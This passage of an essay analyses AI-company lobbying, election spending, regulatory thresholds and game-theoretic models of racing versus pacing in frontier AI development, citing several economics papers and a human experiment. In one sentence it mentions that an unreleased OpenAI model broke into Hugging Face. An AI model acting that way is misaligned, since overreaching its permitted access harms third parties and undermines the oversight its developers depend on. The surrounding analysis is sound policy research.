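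These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic spent about as much on lobbying in the half-year as it earns in 23 minutes at its November rate, so it could easily outspend Meta if it thought more lobbyists would help.

Elections cost more. Leading the Future started with about $100 million in August 2025. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. Earle put Anthropic's donations to Public First Action, part of the Public First network, at $40 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic had barred its money from being spent on elections, though Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Such a restriction has limited effect, because a group that pays for its other work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

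The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge counted somewhat less for the race, $21.3 million, which is still 42% of everything the two networks spent in the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a sponsor of an AI law but did not get an opponent of such laws elected.

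The general election went no better for the industry. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The companies' spending partly canceled out, and voters disliked where the money came from. This weakens the claim that the two leaders can buy the law they want. It is weaker evidence about their influence over technical details that few voters follow, such as how to define a significant change to a model.

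### Do the rules exempt smaller companies?

Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in his August post, where he wrote that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier developers "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He said that SB 53 completely exempts companies below a threshold he gave as $500 million, and that Anthropic wants more rigorous tests for frontier models than for weaker ones.

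The thresholds mostly support Amodei:

| Rule | Who must comply at all | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| California and Illinois laws | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that also have revenue above $500 million |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | The same developers |
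| FRONTIER Act | Anyone above a training threshold | Roughly five companies |

Most startups fall outside all of these rules. But Amodei's description of SB 53 slightly overstates the exemption, because a company with little revenue still has some reporting duties if it trains a large enough model. Crowell & Moring say only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations today, while analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless legislators raise the threshold, more small companies will have to comply.

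Anthropic's proposal would also burden well-funded challengers more than small companies. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local lobbying, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could, since building a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. The proposal would cover a startup that spends $1.1 billion a year on research, even if it has no customers. Such a company is more likely to threaten Anthropic's lead than one with ten employees.

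There is a good safety reason to cover developers with no revenue, since their models can be just as dangerous. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, had criticized an earlier federal draft for letting a rich company with no revenue train frontier models without any duties. The FRONTIER Act instead applies its basic reporting rules to everyone above the training threshold. It reserves the most expensive requirement, continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, for the largest developers. Legislators can therefore cover dangerous newcomers without imposing the same costs on them as on the leaders.

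Amodei's best evidence against the charge of regulatory capture is his position on pacing. He says Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up. Such a cap erodes the leader's advantage, so a company trying to protect its position would ask for a uniform pause instead. If Anthropic puts the cap into a bill and defends it when Google starts to catch up, the charge will be much harder to sustain.

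### When the two companies want different laws

Disagreement between the leaders can keep either from writing the law alone, but it can also prevent any law from passing. Suppose legislators choose a strictness from 0 (no law) to 10, and a bill fails if either company opposes it. Anthropic prefers 8, OpenAI prefers 3, and each wants the result as close as possible to its own number.

OpenAI will accept any bill below 6, because 6 is as far from its preferred 3 as having no law (0). Anthropic prefers 8, so it would rather have any of those bills than no law. The result will therefore be between 0 and 6, depending on who writes the bill and how well each side bargains. Anthropic can't get 8, and OpenAI may have to accept more than 3.

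Now suppose state laws have brought the strictness to 4. OpenAI will support only a weaker federal law, and Anthropic only a stronger one. No federal bill satisfies both, so the state laws remain. Something similar may be happening in the United States, where states have passed AI laws and attempts in Congress to stop them have failed. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI wants to rewrite its Washington playbook with reverse federalism strategy*, these included repeated attempts at a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules.

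Neither company really has a veto, because legislators can pass a bill that both companies dislike if enough voters want it. Congress also has many other reasons to stall. But a stalemate matters for the race even if the companies are only partly responsible, because existing state laws don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Anthropic and OpenAI would keep racing, for a payoff of 4 each, while each told legislators that it supported a law.

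The companies could break the stalemate by trading provisions. Anthropic might accept a federal override of state laws in return for compulsory testing, and OpenAI might accept the testing in return for uniform rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft that similarly combines safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate model development.

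The danger in such a trade is that Congress could block state laws on the day a bill took effect, then spend years building the testing system that was supposed to replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June proposal specified the override of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the organizations that would assess models. Delaying the override until the tests begin would remove much of this risk.

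The two companies have moved closer since then. In November both proposed limits that a developer could exceed only after improving its safeguards. If they agree on a bill, Congress may find it easier to pass, but legislators will lose a useful source of criticism. Anthropic had the expertise and a commercial reason to attack OpenAI's liability shield, but it would have less reason to expose a weakness in a bill it had written with OpenAI.

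## When two rivals slow down without a law

Until Congress acts, any slowdown depends on what the firms choose to do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but added, "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and try to work out why coordination is so hard.

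Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government involvement. This depends mainly on how dangerous racing is relative to how much it earns. When the relative danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race. In between, the same two firms could end up racing or slowing down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

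### A race against a moving safety threshold

Each firm in the model chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability, *A*, is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold marks how capable AI can be before it becomes dangerous. The threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. Two firms at the threshold can stay safe by developing at speed *g*, called pacing here.

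If the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes, so a hazard of 0.1 a year means a chance of just under 10% each year. The hazard rises or stays the same as the leading firm moves further above the threshold, and it doesn't depend on the other firm's capability.

A firm's profit is proportional to *e* raised to the power α*A* − β*B*, where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. The parameter α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Their profits grow at the rate α − β if both race and at *g*(α − β) if both pace.

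The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an "effective hazard", λ. This is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting at the threshold, worth the same to a firm. If *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits, then for every unit of current profit:

- racing together is worth 1 ÷ (*r* − (α − β) + λ);
- pacing together is worth 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

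Pacing is worth more when λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get by racing.

### Three levels of danger

The paper's main theorem concerns strategies that depend only on the two firms' current capabilities and the threshold. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing its own strategy.

| Danger | Effective hazard | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
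| Low | Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Intermediate | From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| High | Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing by both is not |

The lower cutoff is what a firm gives up when both slow down. Its own profits grow more slowly, but its rival's progress also hurts it less, so it loses (1 − *g*)(α − β). The upper cutoff is what a leader gives up by slowing while its rival races on. The rival's progress hurts it as much as before, so it loses the full (1 − *g*)α. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of danger in which both would like to slow down but neither wants to do it alone.

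Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, near the top of the intermediate range. If two firms are tied at the threshold, racing is worth 1 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.345, and pacing is worth 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4, so both would gain 16% by pacing.

Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.2, exactly at the threshold, while its rival is at 0.1. If the leader slows to 0.5 and the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. In that time nobody is in danger, and the leader's profit stays flat, because the gain from its own progress (2 × 0.5) cancels the loss from its rival's (1 × 1). What happens next decides whether slowing was worthwhile:

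| Leader's choice | Rival's choice | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race throughout | Race throughout | 0.3448 |
| Slow until the rival catches up, then race | Race throughout | 0.3396 |
| Slow until the rival catches up, then pace | Race until level, then pace | 0.3699 |

A leader that expects its rival to keep racing is right not to slow down, because slowing would give up its lead for a short period of safety. If it expects the rival to pace after catching up, slowing is clearly better. This difference in expectation is enough to change the leader's choice between the second row and the third, even if the leader is no more cautious or less greedy.

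The leader still loses its lead in the third row, which may be hard for a company to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that neither has much lead to lose. But when two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing alone, because its rival then sets the frontier. On this model, Anthropic's training delay makes the world safer only if OpenAI responds to it.

Even under the strategy that leads to pacing, the firms keep racing if they are already too far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. The firms may therefore no longer want a slowdown that both would have welcomed earlier.

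### How dangerous the race would have to be

The example's unit of time is arbitrary, but recent revenue growth can give a rough estimate of its length. From the third quarter to late November, Anthropic's revenue grew at a continuous rate of about 60% a year. If two racing firms' profits grew at that rate, one unit in the example would be 20 months. The cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0 would then mean a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster within 20 months.

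These are high numbers. Hubinger estimates that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, which gives a lower bound on the hazard of only about 0.02 per 20 months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses two figures for the chance of catastrophe in an 18-month takeoff at full speed. The 75% figure, from the AI Futures Project, is equivalent to a hazard of about 1.5 per 20 months, and the 25% figure is equivalent to about 0.3.

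So two profit-seeking firms would race if the lower of Gan's figures is right, but it would not be stable for both to race if the higher one is. The comparison is crude, because revenue isn't profit and no company can grow by 60% a year forever. Slower growth would lower both cutoffs and make restraint easier. A disaster could also end the companies' profits without killing anyone, which makes Hubinger's figure too low for this purpose. But the range is wide enough to show why people who agree about the companies' incentives can disagree about whether the companies will restrain themselves. Someone who shares Sacks's view of the danger should expect firms to race if they consider only their profits.

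Faster progress on safety gives firms more room to grow while pacing, and it lowers both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patient firms are more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

### The threat of a new race

The threat of a renewed race can keep both firms pacing, even though either could speed up at any time. Under a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, both firms pace until either one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever.

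In the original payoff table, a firm that raced while its rival slowed got 13 for one round before the rival retaliated. In this model, the rival sees the change and responds immediately, so a firm that cheats never races alone and gets only the endless race. With a hazard of 0.9, cheating would lower the value the firm gets from 0.4 to 0.345.

The threat must also be credible. It is credible if the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)α, however far the firms go past the threshold, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in this case firms that start level at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing without outside enforcement exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each of them as an endless race.

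The theorem doesn't rule out renegotiation after a breach. Both firms would still be better off pacing than racing, so the cheater could apologize and propose a fresh start, and its rival would have good reason to accept. If a firm expects this, the threat of racing will do much less to deter it from cheating. The two companies might therefore do better with a milder, more believable response, such as racing only until the wronged firm has recovered its position.

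In the intermediate range, firms can also take turns making risky advances and both earn more than they would by pacing, if they are patient enough and the hazard is low enough compared with the gains from progress. An agreement that firms keep without a law is therefore not necessarily the safest one available.

### When a rival's progress is hidden

A company can't respond to a rival's progress without knowing about it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and competitors couldn't reliably tell how capable it was. In an extension of the formal model, a firm's new capability stays internal for a fixed lag, *L*, before the firm deploys it and its rival finds out. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When its rival discovers this and starts racing too, the cheater keeps its lead and earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

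Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing cannot survive at any lag when danger is low, can survive only if the lag is short enough when danger is intermediate, and can survive at any lag when danger is high. The table below gives the longest lag their formula allows, assuming a constant hazard above the threshold and the example's other numbers. The last column again treats one unit of time as 20 months.

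| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | In months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 12 |
| 1.0 or more | Any | Any |

The figures in months depend on the example's assumption that firms are very impatient, and more patient firms could tolerate longer lags. The general pattern is more reliable than the numbers. When pacing is only slightly better than racing, even a brief period of secrecy undoes it. Fudenberg and Koh mention a possible remedy, which is to embed evaluators who report on internal models and so could shorten the lag.

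Visibility may also become less useful over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of restraint between countries, finds that deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring as an agreement goes on. Eventually the burden of monitoring may outweigh what one side gains by cooperating, and closely matched rivals have less time from the start before that happens. Anthropic and OpenAI are companies, not countries, but they are also closely matched, and both are adding computing power quickly.

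### What a law would add

Fudenberg and Koh don't include a law in the model, so its effects at each level of danger are an inference from their results.

When the danger is low, a law has to change what the firms want. With a hazard of 0.3 in the example, racing is worth 0.435 to each firm and pacing 0.4, so they would not agree to pace even if they trusted each other completely. The case for a law rests on the harm to everyone else. Pacing would lose the firms 8% of their value, and the public might gain far more than that. A law could change the firms' choice by threatening them with closure. If a firm that raced had an 18% chance of losing its license within one unit of time, it would treat that like an extra hazard of 0.2, just enough to bring it into the intermediate range. Ruling out a race altogether would take a much greater chance of closure.

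At intermediate danger, the firms already prefer pacing together, and a law can help by making each confident that the other will slow down. It could set a starting date, a maximum speed and a way to detect violations. If both firms believed the law would work, neither would need the threat of a fine. If they still expected each other to race, the leader would accept the temporary slowdown only if a fine made up the difference between 0.3396 and 0.3448, about 1.5% of its value. For a company worth $1.2 trillion, that is about $18 billion, more than seven times the European maximum of roughly $2.4 billion.

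At an intermediate level of danger, a private deal could achieve the same result as legislation, provided it was legal and both firms could check compliance. Practical questions, such as which would come sooner and which would cover other developers, therefore matter most to the choice at this level.

A law adds less when the danger is high, because the leader would rather slow down for a while than keep racing, even if its rival races on. But a law could still help, because firms that can't see each other's internal progress may both keep racing however high the danger. Firms already far above the threshold may also keep racing when they should have stopped long before, and a law that took effect early could keep them from getting that far above it.

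### Adding a third and fourth company

The model has only two firms, but more than two compete at the frontier. According to a passage from Amodei's November essay that StanislavKrym reproduced, the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If two firms slow down for longer than that, a third can take the lead, and the two firms' threat to race each other won't stop it.

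Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied what happens as the number of companies grows. In his model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. With three labs, each gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it creates. Each also hopes to take the prize from two rivals.

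| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow from 50% only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls substantially, from 75% to 57%, but this is just over a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

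The figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan assumed that three labs would spend 50% on research and then adjusted the strength of the competition until they did, so the model isn't independent evidence that competition explains such a fast race. The common rule is also close to a complete halt for almost six years. If it could delay AI by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

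Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The apparent conflict with Fudenberg and Koh comes from different assumptions about what firms can do. Gan's labs choose one level of research for the whole race, so they can't punish a rival that breaks its pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Gan is too pessimistic if real companies can see a breach and respond quickly, but his result may be closer to the truth if they learn of it only when the race is nearly over.

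Gan's model also gives a reason to expect little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan estimates that if all three labs raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. They would lose part of the benefit by racing faster, because better safety makes speed less dangerous. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

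The common rule could be a law or an agreement that every lab is certain to keep, so Gan's comparison supports covering every lab but doesn't show who should write the rule. He also considers ending the race by having every lab publish its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some discoveries to themselves, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

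Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry among more firms shifts total resources toward speed. According to an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them teach, a company that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan, by contrast, finds that rivals may speed up in response to a small cut if the prize is small compared with what a lab would be worth without it.

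Competition can make firms slower than they would be if they coordinated. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) describe firms that delay deploying a risky technology to learn from a rival's experience. A company might therefore hold back even if it doesn't care about safety in general and has no understanding with its competitors. But this restraint depends on another company deploying first, so it delays some companies without keeping the whole industry at a safe pace.

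### Not knowing where the danger begins

Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, Anthropic and OpenAI don't know exactly where the safety threshold is. If Anthropic believes its next model will be above the threshold but OpenAI believes that model will be safely below it, OpenAI may continue at full speed in good faith. Anthropic may then mistake this for cheating and start racing. A law or an agreement could prevent this by defining a threshold that both can observe, even if it is not quite in the right place.

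In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that the threshold is known. Two firms advance at the same speed, and a disaster occurs if the leader crosses a point that nobody knows in advance. Each firm can stop but cannot restart. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from the AI they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a ceiling. At the ceiling, another step adds less to a firm's profits than it risks, even if its rival stands still. A firm can stop there without fear because it knows the other will see that it has stopped and prefer to stop too. The firms don't need a threat of retaliation, and couldn't make one in this model, since a firm that has stopped can't restart.

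The level at which the two firms stop may still be higher than the public would like. It is at least as high as the level at which a monopolist would stop, and usually higher, because each firm wants to get ahead of the other. The outcome can be much worse if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped. A firm that stops then falls further behind while its unaware rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain. Even with a shorter delay, each firm would rather stop second, so both may keep racing while they wait for the other to stop.

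The more dangerous the race, the less monitoring this requires. In the paper's main example, disaster arrives after one unit of time on average if the firms keep racing. Endless racing can sustain itself only if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. The firms have so much to gain by stopping that they have a reason to try it even when news travels very slowly.

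Each firm may suspect that its rival is too committed to racing to ever stop. If trust is very low, both race to disaster. If it is high, one firm will eventually be willing to stop first. In between, the firms can agree to stop at the same moment, but each is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. Faster monitoring strengthens this temptation because the wait for confirmation is shorter. In one case, where each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other would ever be willing to stop, cutting the average delay from 3 units to 1 means they can no longer agree to stop together. Cutting it to half a unit restores cooperation, because a firm can then safely stop first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if the firms barely trusted each other.

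Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached a gloomier conclusion about information. This is the model to which Bova and colleagues later added the Windfall Clause. Each team chooses its safety precautions once, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Armstrong and colleagues work out the chance of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. If teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and capability varies twice as much as safety can, their formulas give these results:

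| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front, while a team that doesn't know how it compares with the others has less reason to gamble. Knowledge usually helps in Fudenberg and Koh's models because a firm can use it to respond to what its rival does. Armstrong and colleagues' teams can't respond, since they choose only once. Their result suggests that telling companies exactly how close their competitors are could be dangerous unless the companies also have a way to slow down together. Evaluators might avoid some of this danger by reporting whether each company is keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how capable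 its models are.

### Racing when winning is a bad bet

All these firms care about their own payoffs, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms also cared about the losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer cases in which they always race. This may matter for companies whose leaders fear that AI could kill them and everyone they know. But those leaders could also conclude that it would be safest for their own company to win.

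Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, as an invented example, that winning safely is worth 100 to a firm and a disaster costs every firm 200, whether or not it raced. Whichever firm wins has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, so building AGI is worth 50 − 100, or −50, to the winner. If firm B will build it anyway, firm A expects −100 if it stays out and −75 if it joins and wins half the time. A is better off racing, although both firms would get 0 if neither built AGI.

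An executive can sincerely fear AI and ask the government for rules while investing billions in building it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for industry-wide rules need not be "acts of public-minded restraint", since shared limits also ease the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. A company's support for a law is therefore weak evidence that it would slow down without one.

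The form of the law matters too. In this model, limiting companies' computing power to slow a race can make AI more dangerous when there are few competitors, because firms with fewer resources also spend less on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. That would make restraint easier to sustain, but it would also give the two leading companies much of what their critics accuse them of wanting.

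## What simulations and experiments show about pledges and penalties

The firms in these models work out in advance what their rivals will do. Real companies also copy whatever has worked for others. A series of simulations led by The Anh Han of Teesside University models this copying to compare voluntary pledges with penalties.

### A race in which firms copy success

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a basic race in which two firms compete to be the first to complete a fixed number of steps and win a large prize. Safe development costs a firm 1 per round and moves it forward one step. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves it *s* steps, usually 1.5. The firms also share sales of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. But an unsafe firm may suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned. A firm that is unsafe half the time runs half the risk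 of one that is always unsafe.

A population of 100 simulated firms plays this race in pairs. Now and then a firm compares its payoff with another's, and the better the other has done, the likelier the firm is to copy its strategy. Firms also occasionally try a strategy at random. For a race of 100 steps and a prize of 10,000, the formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| Risk of a setback if always unsafe | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
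|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

At a risk of 60%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe development takes over, and the firms earn 30.8 instead of the 51 they would earn if both developed safely. At 90%, safe development takes over without any rule. At 20%, unsafe development also takes over, but forcing the firms to be safe would cut their payoff from 61.6 to 51.

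When the prize is large, the firms do better as a group by being safe if the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safe development takes over on its own only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), the point at which it starts to earn more than unsafe development against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With *s* at 1.5, these borders are 33% and 78%. A rule helps the firms only between the two borders, so the case for one depends on how dangerous the race is, as it does with Fudenberg and Koh's thresholds. With five firms instead of two, the upper border rises to 94%, because a single unsafe firm can beat all the safe ones.

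Firms can be too cautious in a very long race, where they care more about each round's sales than about a distant prize. If nobody detects unsafe development, firms that start safe and then copy their rival's last move can prevail at risks as low as 25%, although everyone would earn more by being unsafe at any risk below 50%.

The case against regulating low risks depends on the model's use of average payoffs per round. The prize is the same size however soon a firm wins it, but winning in two thirds of the time counts as earning 50% more. That makes more sense for companies that go straight from one product race to the next than for a race to superintelligence, which may happen only once. Over a single race, an 80% chance of half the prize is worth less than a guaranteed half.

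### Penalties and rewards for everyone

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe firms punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for instance by refusing to collaborate or reporting them to the media. Safe firms could also reward safe rivals by speeding them up with knowledge or staff. Either way, the firm that did this lost some of its own speed.

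Punishment made unsafe development less common between the two borders. Even if it stopped both firms completely, punishers had the advantage over unsafe firms at every risk above 33%. But when punishment harmed the punisher little and the punished firm a lot, it also suppressed unsafe development at low risks, where the firms would have earned more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

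Rewards didn't cause over-regulation, but they were usually weaker. A firm that accepts rewards without giving any always does better than one that gives them, so few firms keep giving. Rewards also have to speed up the rival much more than they slow the giver. If the two effects are equal, the giver has an advantage over unsafe firms only above 78%, the same border as for an ordinary safe firm. If the reward adds 3 to the rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, the border falls to 44%. But that would quadruple the speed of a safe rival, which a shared safety technique is unlikely to do.

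The paper recommends rewards while the risk is unclear and penalties once it is known to be high. A legislature that had to act early would therefore be limited to rewards, the weaker tool.

### Penalties only for firms that break a pledge

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried a different design. Before each race, the two firms choose whether to pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and a firm that then develops unsafely faces a penalty. If either firm openly refuses, neither has a duty to be safe.

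In one version an outside institution enforces the pledge by reducing a violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so that it loses to a safe firm. The formulas give the following results once one strategy has taken over, leaving out the small cost of making a pledge:

| Who faces the penalty | Risk of 20% | Risk of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Unsafe, 61.6 each | Unsafe, 30.8 each |
| Every unsafe firm | Safe, 51 each | Safe, 51 each |
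| Only firms that break a pledge | Unsafe, 61.6 each | Safe, 51 each |

The last design does as well as the better of the other two at both levels of risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports the same pattern for the same three designs across a wide range of speeds and risks.

When the risk is 60%, a firm gains nothing by refusing to pledge, because its rival responds by being unsafe too. Each firm then gets 30.8, compared with 51 if both pledge. When the risk is 20%, the firms earn more by refusing. An official who set a penalty for everyone would need to know which level of risk the industry faced. With pledges, the official doesn't need to know this, because the firms choose whether to pledge.

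In another version, the firms punish each other. If any unsafe firm can be a target and punishing slows the punisher much less than the target (by 0.3 versus 1), over-regulation returns at many low risk levels. If punishing slows both equally, unsafe development stays common at many of the risk levels where a rule is needed. Pledges improve the results in both cases. But in the second case, some firms pledge and then cheat, so even a voluntary pledge needs an effective enforcer.

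A voluntary pledge backed by outside penalties combines features of a bargain and a law. As in a bargain, firms choose whether to take part, and each gives up its freedom to race only if its rival does the same. Once both have agreed, the pledge is binding, as a law would be, and an outsider can punish a firm that breaks it. Han and colleagues suggest that ordinary legal contracts could make pledges enforceable in this way.

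California's SB 53 already holds a large developer to its own safety framework, whether or not its rival has made a similar promise. Anthropic's June offer to slow down depends on what its rivals do, but Anthropic would face no penalty for breaking it. A statute could combine SB 53's enforcement with the offer's condition by letting Anthropic and OpenAI register a joint pledge that neither could withdraw from alone.

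A pledge between two firms may be hard to extend to the whole frontier. If it took effect only once every developer had signed, Meta could block it by refusing. Han and colleagues leave pledges among larger groups to future work. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, give some reason to start with the most prominent firms. They simulated networks in which a few firms had far more connections than the rest, and found much less unsafe development. They suggest that measures aimed at a well-connected minority could influence the whole population. But their networks had about a thousand firms, while the frontier has only a handful.

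### How people play the race

Simulated firms follow whatever rules their programmers give them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race online. Each participant played a company competing against one other person:

1. In each round, both chose at the same time. A safe choice moved a player 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.
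2. Each player earned 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.
4. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, or split them in a tie.
5. Winners and tied players then risked losing all their points from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

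Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people. The payoffs in the last two columns are for a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

| Maximum risk | People | Safe choices after round 1 | Payoff if both are always safe | Payoff if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 36.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 44.2% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 43.6% | 59 | 6.8 |

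People made unsafe choices most of the time, even where two unsafe players could expect to lose nearly everything. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more safe choices at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. They later added a 10% group, which made fewer safe choices than the others, a difference that was just statistically significant. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand in a separate gambling task, did not predict how they played.

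The rules may explain part of this, because cheating once is almost equally tempting whether the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe round out of nine is enough to win the whole prize. With a maximum of 90%, a player who does this has only a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. With a maximum of 60%, the player expects about 103.

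The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice. The odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose unsafe, controlling for the player's own last choice and position in the race. The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another, and the researchers had planned neither test in advance.

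This tendency to match a rival probably applies to real companies, since the safety policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI take competitors' behavior into account. It also supports the reasoning behind a mutual pledge, which keeps a careful firm from having to be careful alone. But participants in the experiment couldn't make pledges or impose penalties, so it didn't test whether either would work. Han and colleagues do cite experiments on other kinds of cooperation in which prior commitments helped.

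### How language models play it

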